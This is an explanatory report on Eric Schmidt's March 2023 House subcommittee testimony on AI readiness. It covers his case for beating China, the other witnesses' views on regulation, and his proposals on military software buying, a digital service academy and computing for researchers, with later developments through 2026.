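# Eric Schmidt's March 2023 testimony to Congress on whether the United States was ready for AI

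## What was the hearing, and how did its four witnesses differ?

On 8 March 2023 Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The hearing was titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?" Schmidt said that the United States had to beat China in AI, and that the US government, particularly the military, was too slow to adopt the technology. Three other witnesses also testified: a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an IBM executive, and the head of a research group that wanted Congress to pass laws on AI.

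The House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation was new that year (Friedman, 2023, *The Week Ahead*), and this was its first hearing. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it, and Gerald Connolly of Virginia was the senior Democrat. The hearing ran from 2:19 to 3:57 p.m., according to the official transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2023). Schmidt took questions from nine of the ten members who asked them. The tenth, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, used all his time on another witness. The Senate had held its own hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2023), that morning, four hours earlier by Mace's count.

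ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was then a little over three months old. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its success had drawn wide attention to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, and Gomez said that strangers now raised the subject with him in the street. Mace began by reading a speech calling for guidelines on AI and "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable," then said that ChatGPT had written every word of it. Her own first question had a different emphasis. She asked Schmidt how to make AI safe and transparent "without stifling innovation."

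### Schmidt's public roles and his written statement

Schmidt appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit he founded in October 2021 to recommend ways of keeping the United States competitive in AI and other new technologies. A note on SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes it as a subsidiary of another foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national defense. Schmidt chaired the commission, and its 15 members agreed on its 756-page *Final Report*, published in March 2021. When the commission closed that autumn, the team behind the report carried on with Schmidt's backing, according to Miller's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*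 (2021).

Before that, in March 2016, the Defense Department chose him to lead what became the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers meant to help the department adopt new technology faster. The board had no part in discussing military operations or strategy, according to *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation* (Reisinger, 2016). *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board* (Doubleday, 2020) reports that Schmidt, its first chairman, stepped down in September 2020. He also told the subcommittee that he was serving on a commission on biological threats that Congress had set up. His biography for the hearing (SCSP, 2023) covers his Google career, his philanthropy and the SCSP, and lists no investments.

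*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2023) is five pages long, and ChatGPT wrote about 740 of its roughly 1,540 words. Schmidt clearly labelled that part, printed it in italics, and included his prompt, which asked for a 1,000-word opening statement on generative AI in his own voice. The result was about a quarter shorter than he had requested. He called it "remarkably convincing" and "mostly – though not perfectly – accurate," but did not say which parts were wrong.

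That omission matters to anyone who wants to know Schmidt's views on regulation. The ChatGPT draft is poor evidence of them. It says that generative AI should face "appropriate regulation and oversight" and that its creators should be able to explain how their systems make decisions. Schmidt said nothing so direct in his own half of the statement, and he was much less enthusiastic about regulation when he spoke.

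The half he presented as his own is general. He wrote that AI may be inevitable but where it leads is not, and that democratic values should shape it. He wanted experts from many fields, "not just technologists," to make the decisions about its development. He named bias, inequality and new security hazards among the dangers, and proposed three rules for online platforms. On defense, he wrote one sentence about new opportunities and challenges and made no proposal. The word "China" does not appear. Instead, he referred members to four publications: the NSCAI report, an SCSP report on national competitiveness, his own *Foreign Affairs* article on technology and geopolitics, and a *Wall Street Journal* essay on ChatGPT that he had written with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT.

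Someone who read only the written statement would miss most of what Schmidt came to say, because he made his case on China and the military aloud, partly in his opening remarks and more fully in his answers. His opening remarks also had an urgency that the written text lacks. He said he had never seen anything happen so fast in his 50 years in the field, and he called the moment a dividing line between before and after. He noted that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days. He also said that language models costing $100 million or $200 million to build appeared to have "emergent properties," abilities that nobody had deliberately put there, and that "we don't know exactly what they know."

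### Unreliable models, quantum computers and missing laws

Aleksander Mądry, who directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, agreed that the technology was spreading quickly but was more interested in how it fails. Mądry (2023), in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, gave simple examples. When asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, the ChatGPT of early 2023 answered that they weigh the same, probably because the question resembles a riddle that is common in its training data. When asked how many countries have names that start with V, it answered that there were none, and when asked to confirm, it said it was sure.

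Mądry thought much of the danger came from the fluent, confident prose in which such errors appear. People either believe the answer or believe they understand the reasoning behind it, when even experts cannot say why a model produced a given reply. He saw a problem for some laws that require a decision-maker to explain a decision to the person it affects. A human can do that in plain words, but a chatbot's account of its reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer, so lawmakers cannot simply extend the requirement to machines.

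His other main concern was what he called the AI supply chain. A company that wants to screen job applicants will not train its own large model, because that costs too much. It will buy a hiring tool from a second company, which has probably built it on components from others, and the tool will ultimately depend on a base model from one of very few developers. If that base model is biased against graduates of a particular high school, every hiring tool built on it is likely to share the bias, and those graduates may be rejected by employers across the economy. If the base model goes offline, all the tools that depend on it will be disrupted at once.

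This sort of layering works well in ordinary software, but Mądry argued that it does not in AI, because joining two AI systems can change how each behaves in ways nobody predicted, and neither comes with a guarantee of performance. It is also hard to say who should answer for a discriminatory result: the employer, the seller of the tool, whoever assembled the data, or the developer of the base model. He warned that a system could go wrong even if everyone involved took due care. The few firms upstream would also gain power over where and how everyone else used AI.

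Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, talked mainly about quantum computing. Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to calculate, and could solve certain problems that ordinary computers of any size cannot. In *Opening Statement*, Crowder (2023) said that IBM had systems of over 400 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and expected to reach 4,000 by the middle of the decade. He described quantum methods as one more tool for finding patterns in data, such as signs of bank fraud. Under questioning, he conceded that nobody had yet shown a quantum computer beating a classical one at a practical task.

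Crowder asked Congress for money. The National Quantum Initiative, a federal research programme, had started in 2018 with $1.27 billion (the transcript prints $1.7 billion), while China planned to spend $15 billion, by the estimate he cited. Schmidt made a similar argument about AI. Crowder also recommended that companies follow IBM in appointing a senior official for AI ethics and setting up an internal ethics board. He added, without details, that countries would need "an appropriate regulatory environment."

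Merve Hickok chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group in Washington. The House Oversight Committee's web page for the hearing listed her as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats had invited her. She was the only one of the four to answer the question in the hearing's title outright. She said no, because the country lacked the safeguards, laws, public education and government expertise to manage what was coming.

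Hickok (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, based this on harm that she said had already happened: hiring systems that disadvantaged people with disabilities, health algorithms that made inaccurate predictions for darker-skinned patients, and arrests of innocent people after faulty facial recognition. She knew about hiring systems from her work before CAIDP, when she was responsible for recruitment technology at Bank of America Merrill Lynch. She told Gomez that the damage could compound, because one system's wrong decision becomes the next system's input, and a person can end up shut out of credit, housing and work with no way to trace the original mistake.

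Her proposals were also the most specific. She wanted the White House budget office to issue its long-delayed rules on federal agencies' use of AI, and she wanted Congress to legislate for transparency and against bias in algorithms. She thought Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to assess the issues "would be a good starting point." She also complained that the government paid companies for research and products without demanding accountability for the algorithms.

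### Jobs

William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked which jobs AI would create and which it would threaten. Schmidt predicted that over the next 20 years or so there would be too few people to fill the available jobs, and that workers with a "digital partner" would earn more. Three years into that period, the record is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll data up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed peers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in those graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. Schmidt's wage forecast looks weaker. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimated a 6.7% decline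 in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, although an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found the adjustment mainly in employment, not pay.

### The dispute over regulation

The witnesses hardly disagreed on public investment. Connolly (2023), in *Opening Statement*, cited a federal task force that had asked for $2.6 billion over six years to give researchers access to computing power and data for AI. Schmidt said the country needed such a resource, and Hickok endorsed the task force's recommendations. Mądry said government "should be doing more," and Crowder wanted more investment in quantum research. The witnesses did disagree over how far government should set terms for the companies that build AI.

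Schmidt's main contribution here was three rules for platforms. In the spoken version, platforms must know where content came from and be able to tell the user. They must also know who their users are, even if they do not reveal it to other users, because full anonymity would allow attacks by foreign states. Finally, they must publish how their algorithms work, and someone must hold them to it. The written version limits this last rule to algorithms "for promoting and choosing content."

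These are more or less rules for social media. They would help against fake accounts and foreign disinformation, but none of them would require a developer to test a model before releasing it. As written, they would not cover Mądry's hiring tool, because it is not a platform for content. The rule on algorithms also has a difficulty that Schmidt himself pointed out later in the hearing, in an answer about AI in general to Ro Khanna, a California Democrat: "We still don't understand exactly how these algorithms work." A company can publish the formula it uses to rank posts, but it is much less clear what it would publish about a large language model.

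Schmidt wanted Congress to hold back on regulation, except for the platforms. When Mace asked about innovation, he said that if American scientists, companies and government invented the future together, they would get "something pretty close to what we want," and members could then "work on the edges where you have misuse." He saw the alternative as AI from a country without American values. He still saw a role for legislation, and told Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, that one advantage of building AI at home was that Congress could pass laws about it, which it could not do for systems built in China.

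Schmidt's examples of misuse involved hostile people, such as terrorists running a trained model on a laptop. Mądry and Hickok worried mainly about respectable employers, banks and hospitals that use AI for its intended purpose and get biased or wrong results. If such failures are common, a Congress that attends only to bad actors will miss most of the problem. Neither Schmidt nor his questioners addressed this possibility.

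Mądry stood between Schmidt and Hickok. He called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against rushing it, partly because even hurried rules might arrive too late for such a fast-moving technology. He said government should start by asking companies what their algorithms are for and how anyone would know whether they achieve it. It "cannot abdicate AI to the big tech," he said, because those firms have their own priorities. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* presented him as pressing Congress to regulate quickly, which is stronger than what he said. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* is closer, describing the questions as a precursor to regulation. Connolly doubted that even this much would happen. He said Congress had left social media companies alone while their owners became billionaires, and he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick rules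 for AI.

The transcript does not show all four witnesses agreeing that AI needed guardrails before widespread deployment, although the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that they "unanimously agreed" on this. Hickok wanted safeguards from the design stage onwards, but Schmidt proposed no condition that a company would have to meet before releasing a model, and Crowder left ethics boards to companies themselves.

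The sharpest exchange concerned Europe, which was then preparing its own AI legislation. Khanna said it drove him crazy to hear Europeans lecture Americans about technology when they had no Google or Apple. Schmidt gave what he called his cynical answer, that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else." Hickok had written that the Europeans, as first movers, would probably set the rules for the AI industry worldwide. The two predictions are compatible, since hers was about rules and his about industry. But she had also observed that China was pursuing an aggressive regulatory strategy alongside its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. If she was right, the rival Schmidt feared most was regulating too, and he needed to explain why regulation would keep Europe from leading in anything else. He did not, and nobody raised the point with him.

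Connolly returned to the remark in closing. He said Schmidt might be right to dismiss the Europeans as "regulators but not innovators," but after hearing Hickok and Mądry he thought that "there have to be guidelines and guideposts" before the technology got too far ahead. Perhaps, he said, Congress could learn from Europe, "either things not to do or things to do."

Afterwards, each side quoted the hearing selectively. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), published the next day by the Republican majority, quoted Schmidt on Chinese values and on working at the edges, but did not mention Hickok. CAIDP wrote that members "appeared to share her assessment." As evidence, it quoted Connolly's call for guidelines, but omitted the half of the sentence in which he acknowledged that Schmidt might be right.

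## Why did Schmidt say the United States had to beat China?

Schmidt expected AI to shape how people think, learn, entertain themselves and deal with one another, so he thought it mattered whose values went into it. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he asked members to imagine such a technology "imbued with Chinese values" and called the prospect "chilling." He said that China understood the technology extremely well and had announced that it would be the dominant force in AI in 2030, and that the United States was "not that far ahead." He therefore considered this a national emergency. He also said that winning would create "trillions of dollars of wealth" for American firms and their partners.

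No member disputed any of this. Connolly said he couldn't agree more and called for something like the race to the moon. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, guessed that China would reach its goal five years early. Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, said that what he had heard "scared the hell out of me."

### The 2030 goal and the Chinese models

The goal Schmidt cited comes from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council, its cabinet, issued in July 2017. Schmidt said this was "a couple of years ago," but it was nearly six years before the hearing. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and China to become a "major" or "primary" world center of AI innovation, depending on the translation. Schmidt's own phrase, "dominant force," goes further than either translation. The plan is also stronger evidence of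 China's ambitions than of its ability to achieve them.

Schmidt had made a similar argument in November 2017, the year the plan appeared. He told a conference that the American lead would last five more years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly," according to *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'* (2017). Those five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schmidt said at the hearing that the United States was still ahead.

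As evidence of China's ability, Schmidt told Connolly that four or five American or British firms had extremely large language models, and that the Chinese search company Baidu had at least one too. He added that the largest such model outside a company belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He named neither model, but Baidu's was probably ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which the company described in December 2021 and which had 260 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Tsinghua's was probably GLM-130B, released in 2022, which had 130 billion.

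If so, it was probably not the largest. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters, although Schmidt could have replied that a company, Hugging Face, coordinated the group. He was right that Chinese researchers knew how to build large models, but he offered no comparison of how good those models were.

### Synthetic biology and the Chinese military

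Schmidt told Burchett that China picks the technologies that whole industries depend on and tries to lead in them. His example was synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for practical use. He said the field had started in the United States and would probably be worth trillions of dollars, and that China had "maximized its investment" in it for both business and national security reasons.

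He gave no figures. He was a little more specific on 17 May 2023, when he told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that China had revised its five-year plan in May 2022 to focus on the bioeconomy (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Leveling the Playing Field*, hearing transcript, 2023). China had actually issued its first separate five-year plan for the bioeconomy, but this hardly weakens his point.

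In March he also briefly cited civil-military fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military research, as one reason to take China seriously as a competitor. In May he said that anyone visiting a Chinese company had to assume that the same people were doing military work in the building next door. He gave no evidence that this sweeping claim held for every company. But if it is even roughly right, China could quickly turn a lead in commercial AI into a military one, while the American armed forces, in his view, were slow to use what American companies had already built.

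Schmidt believed that the United States succeeds when government, companies and universities work together. In written testimony to another House committee in April 2025, he said that China was trying to copy this American model "through state-controlled mandates." He objected to the compulsion and the purposes it served, not to the cooperation itself.

### How he thought the United States could stay ahead

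Burchett asked how the country could protect itself against cyberattacks generated by AI. Schmidt mostly discussed whether AI work could be kept secret. He said his commission had closely studied whether the United States could set up a Manhattan Project for AI, like the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and keep all the work in one place such as New Mexico. He thought it would fail because the knowledge was moving too fast and too many people around the world had it. When Greene asked how to stop China from stealing military AI, he said the research ideas were public and international, "so we can't prevent China from getting it."

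Chips are easier to restrict than software because they can't be downloaded. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the best chips and the tools for making them. Schmidt said the Trump and Biden administrations had both done a good job with such export controls.

He also praised the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing and research in the United States. He said the country had given away its lead in chipmaking to Taiwan, and that the best remedy was to have the Taiwanese company TSMC and the Korean company Samsung build plants in America, "which has occurred." This was slightly premature, because neither new plant was yet making chips. Both companies had also chosen their sites before Congress passed the law.

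The rest of his plan was to keep innovating, with more money for basic research, more skilled immigrants, and help from other democracies. In May, he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that federal spending on non-military AI research was still $2 billion a year, though his commission had recommended raising it to $32 billion a year by 2026. He also suggested a quick route to a green card for graduates from friendly countries.

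He also defended Chinese-born students, who he said had co-written many of the best papers. He said China had gained its lead in quantum technology because the United States had educated one such student "to the teeth" and sent them home. He did not name the person, but Pan Jianwei, the physicist most often credited with building up Chinese quantum research, earned his doctorate in Vienna.

Schmidt's argument is mostly consistent. If ideas spread within months, a country can keep a lead only through things that spread slowly, such as chips, skilled people, and companies that quickly turn research into products. The argument is weakest on finished models, which can also spread quickly. Schmidt told Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, that training a model was very expensive but that the trained model could run on a laptop. Export controls make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model,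 but they don't stop anyone from using one that a developer has published.

It is also unclear what Schmidt meant by winning. In May he described the CHIPS Act and similar laws as steps in a race, then said that the country was not done because "it's a constant competition." He also advised Congress to mostly hold back on regulation. If the reason for holding back is a competition that never ends, Congress would have to hold back forever. He never said how large a lead the United States would need before Congress could adopt stricter rules.

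### What follows from the argument about values

Schmidt's worry about Chinese values was reasonable. In May he asked the select committee how AI built in China would treat privacy, free speech and censorship. Three months later, China brought in rules requiring public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values."

If the concern is what American children learn from, it is less clear that the remedy is a race, because Congress could keep Chinese AI out of schools without the United States beating China. Building a model in America also does not guarantee that it has American values. Schmidt had just told members that nobody knew exactly what the largest models had learned, and Mądry feared that companies were building them simply to maximise profit and adoption. Hickok also based her argument on democratic values, and she concluded that Congress needed to pass laws.

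Schmidt's argument about values supports a race only if we assume that the rest of the world will use AI from whichever country has the best technology. He came close to saying so when he praised technology companies as "American exports of our values." But countries may prefer a model that is cheaper or easier to adapt. Without that assumption, the argument about values is still a good case for democratic control of AI, but only his military argument supports a race, because what matters in a war is how one side's systems compare with the other's.

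### Critics of the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already set out the main objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that an AI race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In 2026, analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* gave a starker warning that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff."

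Schmidt later co-wrote a paper that raised a version of this objection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that officials who feared falling behind a rival might accept a risk of more than one in ten that humans would lose control of AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

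The same paper contains the usual reply that one side cannot safely stop, because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid and neither government could check that the other was complying. Schmidt also thought that rivals could talk while competing. "We're safer when we talk to each other," he said in Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022). In May 2023 he proposed a "no-surprises rule," under which neither country would build a weapon that could kill everybody without human intervention. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the United States had more leverage to seek such treaties while it was ahead, and Schmidt agreed.

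This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the United States simply to stop, but it does not address corner-cutting, which can happen while diplomats are talking. That June, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University proposed a broader approach to Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023). He wanted a balance between moving faster, keeping authoritarian governments from misusing the technology, and making AI safer for its users. Schmidt offered much on the first two but, apart from his rules for platforms, little on users' safety.

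Other critics doubt that the two countries are competing for the same thing. Rapley (2026) takes this view in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to constraints on Chinese industry as well as Beijing's policy. According to a May 2026 JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while China is betting that it will matter more to spread AI through the economy and build it into physical systems. Countries with different strategies can still compete for customers and military power, so this does not refute Schmidt, but it does mean that a lead in models could be a lead in only part of the contest.

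### How Schmidt's position has moved

Schmidt told Mace in March 2023 that the United States was not far ahead, but he was more optimistic ten weeks later, in May. He said then that the United States was leading because of export controls, and that countries that get ahead in such technologies tend to stay ahead. Mao and Patel (2024) reported from Harvard that by November 2024 he had reversed his view of a year earlier and was saying that the United States was falling behind China.

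*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025 and deals with superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Like Schmidt in 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project, partly because, they argue, China would see it from space, fear American domination or an AI out of control, and sabotage it. A rival could start with spying, move on to secret tampering and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep both countries from trying to seize a monopoly.

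The paper still supports export controls on chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, and it expresses hope that China will guard its own chips for the same reason. It advises the superpowers to compete in areas such as chip production and drones rather than try to be the only country with capable AI. It also rejects the view that government should impose no requirements on AI companies for fear that China will win, and it calls for mandatory government tests of safeguards against misuse. Schmidt had not proposed such tests in March 2023. Hendrycks told Lawfare that a plan to "just race ahead" did not look robust, because neither country could count on a substantial lead.

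A month after the paper appeared, Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that AI more intelligent than humans could arrive within a decade and that "we need to get there first," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). In his written testimony, he called the American lead fragile and China a true innovator, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In it, he also recommended talks with China on bioterrorism and accidental escalation, but did not mention sabotage.

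That message is hard to reconcile with the paper. Being first need not mean having a monopoly, and the paper did favor the United States competing. But it also predicted that a superpower would not tolerate a rival gaining a large lead in AI and would act before that happened. An American promise to reach superintelligence first is the kind of thing the paper predicted would alarm China.

### The contest in late 2026

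In May 2026 Schmidt said that China was less than six months behind the United States, and that a year earlier he would have said one to two years, according to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026). His estimates have not followed a steady trend, though. In 2024 he told the Harvard audience that the United States was behind.

He also said that the limits on chip sales had seemed to work but had begun to fail, because Chinese engineers were building top models on weaker hardware. He disliked China's enthusiasm for releasing models openly, which put them beyond American control. President Trump takes a different view of the gap, saying "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip that opens an episode of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Any estimate of the gap in months depends on which models one compares, and a comparison of public models leaves out those that companies haven't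 released.

In October Schmidt again put the gap at about six months and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). That would seriously weaken his 2023 argument, because the United States could keep its technical lead while much of the world adopted AI with Chinese values. He also said that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. *China Daily* is a state newspaper with an interest in quoting such remarks, but they are similar to what he said in 2022.

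## What did he want the government and the military to do?

Schmidt thought American companies were developing AI fast enough but the government was failing to adopt it. He told Connolly that the government was "behind where it needs to be" in adopting AI for national security. When members asked what to do, he talked mostly about hiring, promotion and purchasing.

Almost none of this is in Schmidt's written statement. Mace and Connolly sent him written questions for the record, but his answers do not seem to be public. The House Oversight Committee's transcript lists the questions without printing them or any reply, and the committee's web page for the hearing has only the witnesses' statements. The House's document repository may hold more. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which four members of the NSCAI presented to the House two years earlier, gives the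 fuller plan behind what he said aloud.

### How much Congress had already adopted

Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat who had chaired one of the subcommittees that heard that testimony, asked what grade Schmidt would give the government for its progress. Schmidt gave no grade, but said the government had adopted "about half of our recommendations" through the yearly defense policy law (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA) and other routes. The commission had helped by drafting the legislation itself, "as a hint."

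He explained this tactic a few weeks after his May testimony, at an event hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, with the SCSP. The event is recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*. A friend with a doctorate on the subject had told Schmidt that most commissions fail because everyone admires the report and then nothing happens. So the NSCAI's staff wrote provisions that Congress could put into a bill it passes every year. Some of the staff later took government jobs, and Schmidt regarded them as the commission's "emissaries."

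At the same event he said "something like two-thirds" of the draft legislation was now in the NDAA. This could be consistent with what he told Lynch, because the commission also made recommendations to the president and the Pentagon, and some of those needed no new law.

There seems to be no full published count to check either figure against. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported the commission's own tally of more than 19 recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, but Congress passed that law before the final report came out. There should be a better record of the Pentagon's share. Section 247 of the following year's law, reproduced in a database of AI legislation (ETO AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*), required the defense secretary to report yearly to Congress's defense committees on each recommendation, saying whether the department would carry it out and when, or why not. Those reports would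 be better evidence than Schmidt's estimate, but the provision did not require anyone to publish them.

Even an exact count would be a poor measure of results, because a recommendation can become law without changing anything. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who had co-chaired a similar commission on cybersecurity, said at the FDD event that Congress had ordered a national cyber exercise and a plan for keeping the economy running, but neither had happened in a meaningful sense.

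### The missing academy

Schmidt was most worried that he saw no progress in how the government "hires and promotes technical people." To fix this, he wanted a digital service academy, whose absence he called "the largest omission." It would work like the military academies, but it would train civilians in technology in return for working for the government afterwards.

Schmidt and colleagues had told Congress in 2021 that the shortage of digital experts was the greatest obstacle to making the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. They proposed the academy, a part-time reserve of outside experts, and a corps to organise the technologists already in government. Mignon Clyburn, another commissioner, had argued that existing programmes would never bring in enough people. MeriTalk's report on the 2021 testimony cites more than half a million unfilled cybersecurity jobs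 nationwide.

Khanna asked Schmidt about creating a service academy for technology. Schmidt said the commission had "looked hard" at a military one. He thought the existing military academies had very good people, but that the promotion system later made brilliant technologists stand guard duty, "which is stupid." A new military school would only send more talented people into that system. He preferred to change the personnel rules so that technical specialists could advance as specialists, and he praised "Secretary Brown in the Air Force" for trying. He probably meant General Charles Q. Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff. In 2024 the Air Force brought back warrant officers, who build careers on technical skill rather than command, for cyber and information technology work.

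The same reasoning counts against the civilian academy, though. Its graduates would enter a civil service that, by Schmidt's account, had not reformed how it promotes technical people. At the FDD event he said that plenty of educated people already wanted to serve, but they could not find a suitable position, waited a year for a security clearance and then could not get a raise. He called this "an administrative problem," not a lack of will. If he was right, an academy would guarantee young recruits for the length of their service obligation, but many would leave when it ended unless the government also fixed these problems.

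Schmidt also didn't mention that Congress had just ordered the Pentagon to set up a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy." The provision became law on 23 December 2022, eleven weeks before the hearing, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535* (2022). The academy is a scholarship program for students at existing universities. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had earlier considered creating a new school, according to Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022). Students could receive up to five years of tuition and board, and would owe the Defense Department a year of work for each year of support. The department had to start the program by autumn 2024. The enacted text, which uses the shorter name "Cyber Service Academy," includes AI and machine learning among the subjects.

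According to IEEE-USA, the American arm of an engineers' professional body, the proposal came from an NSCAI recommendation. The academy could therefore be counted among the half of the recommendations that Congress had adopted, but Schmidt counted it as the biggest gap in the other half. His view was defensible because the scholarships lead only to jobs at the Defense Department, and he wanted technologists across the government.

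Schmidt's answer to Lynch makes the gap look even smaller. Lynch, who had founded a charter school for science and technology, doubted that one could turn a high-school or college graduate into a technologist, and wanted to start much earlier. Schmidt mentioned that Israel puts teenage mathematics prodigies in a special school tied to their military service. He then said it would be easiest for the federal government to pay states or leading universities to run the training and have students repay it with service, which is close to what Congress had just enacted. No stand-alone civilian academy has opened since, and by Schmidt's own account one may not be necessary if the scholarships are large enough and cover civilian agencies too.

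### Buying software

Khanna asked Schmidt why the Defense Department now struggled to adopt new technology, when its research agency, DARPA, had paid for the beginnings of the internet and military research had produced GPS and the drone. Schmidt answered that the inventions "go into a bureaucracy that is not organized in a way to take them." He said the military bought things on a 15-year cycle, after complicated bidding among a few contractors.

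A 15-year purchase may suit a ship, which changes little for decades after delivery. But software is never finished, because users keep finding faults and developers keep improving it. By the end of the purchase, the military may have well-tested software for a problem it no longer has. Schmidt wanted the Defense Department to treat software as "a continuous process" and to employ many more people who would spend their time "just fixing stuff."

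Mądry agreed, based on his experience helping to run a three-day MIT course on AI for national security leaders, including Pentagon generals. Half of the course dealt with management and organisation. He said that organisational problems had left the department "completely crippled" in adopting AI. He also thought that working on the government's own problems could attract people for three to five years, who would then take what they had learned back to the civilian economy.

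Schmidt blamed the bureaucracy at the hearing, but at the FDD event he put part of the blame on Congress. He said he had asked a very senior general why the general could not get 50 people to work on his software problems. The general replied that he had tried, but "they were appropriated away from me." One set of committees authorises military programmes and another provides the money, and Schmidt thought their incentives conflicted. Members of Congress told him they had given the military all the authority it needed, while officers told him they did not like what Congress had told them to do. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on a few risky projects, and that the Pentagon spend one percent of its budget, about $8 billion, on ideas that would probably fail. The moderator, retired admiral Mark Montgomery, pointed out that a venture capital firm does very well if 30 or 40 percent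 of its bets succeed, but a military programme office is considered a failure if it succeeds less than 90 percent of the time.

Schmidt repeated the complaint in October 2023, blaming multi-year procurement and a resistance to learning from failure, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He said less about why the rules exist. Slow, formal buying protects taxpayers against waste and favouritism, and it leaves time for testing, which matters more when the technology is as unreliable as Mądry described. Schmidt and colleagues had recognised this in 2021, when they asked for both better testing and faster purchasing, but in March 2023 he asked only for the latter.

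The government has since moved in his direction. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a faster procedure the department's preferred way to develop software. A later defense policy law set up an alternative approach to testing and a task force on computing environments for AI, among other changes that Lawfare describes as meant to help the military build and buy technology more quickly. Schmidt is still not satisfied, and his complaint has widened from how the military buys software to what it buys altogether. In *AI & Drones*, Gardels's 2026 interview with him for the magazine *Noema*, he complained that American doctrine was still built around "exquisite, expensive platforms" designed for a kind of war that nobody was fighting any more. He said that Russia aimed to make 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin had made 600 Patriot interceptors in a year.

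### Computing power for universities

Schmidt's third request was for what he called "the national resource," a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. He said that Mądry, sitting beside him, could describe working at a university without access to the largest models. Schmidt wanted the resource to support biology, medicine and materials science as well as research on language models. In 2021, he and colleagues had asked for a broader resource that included cloud computing, large open sets of training data and places to test systems. Hickok added a reason related to the government's hiring problem. She said that some of the brightest researchers had to join a handful of companies and laboratories to do the work that interested them, and that a public facility might draw them into public service.

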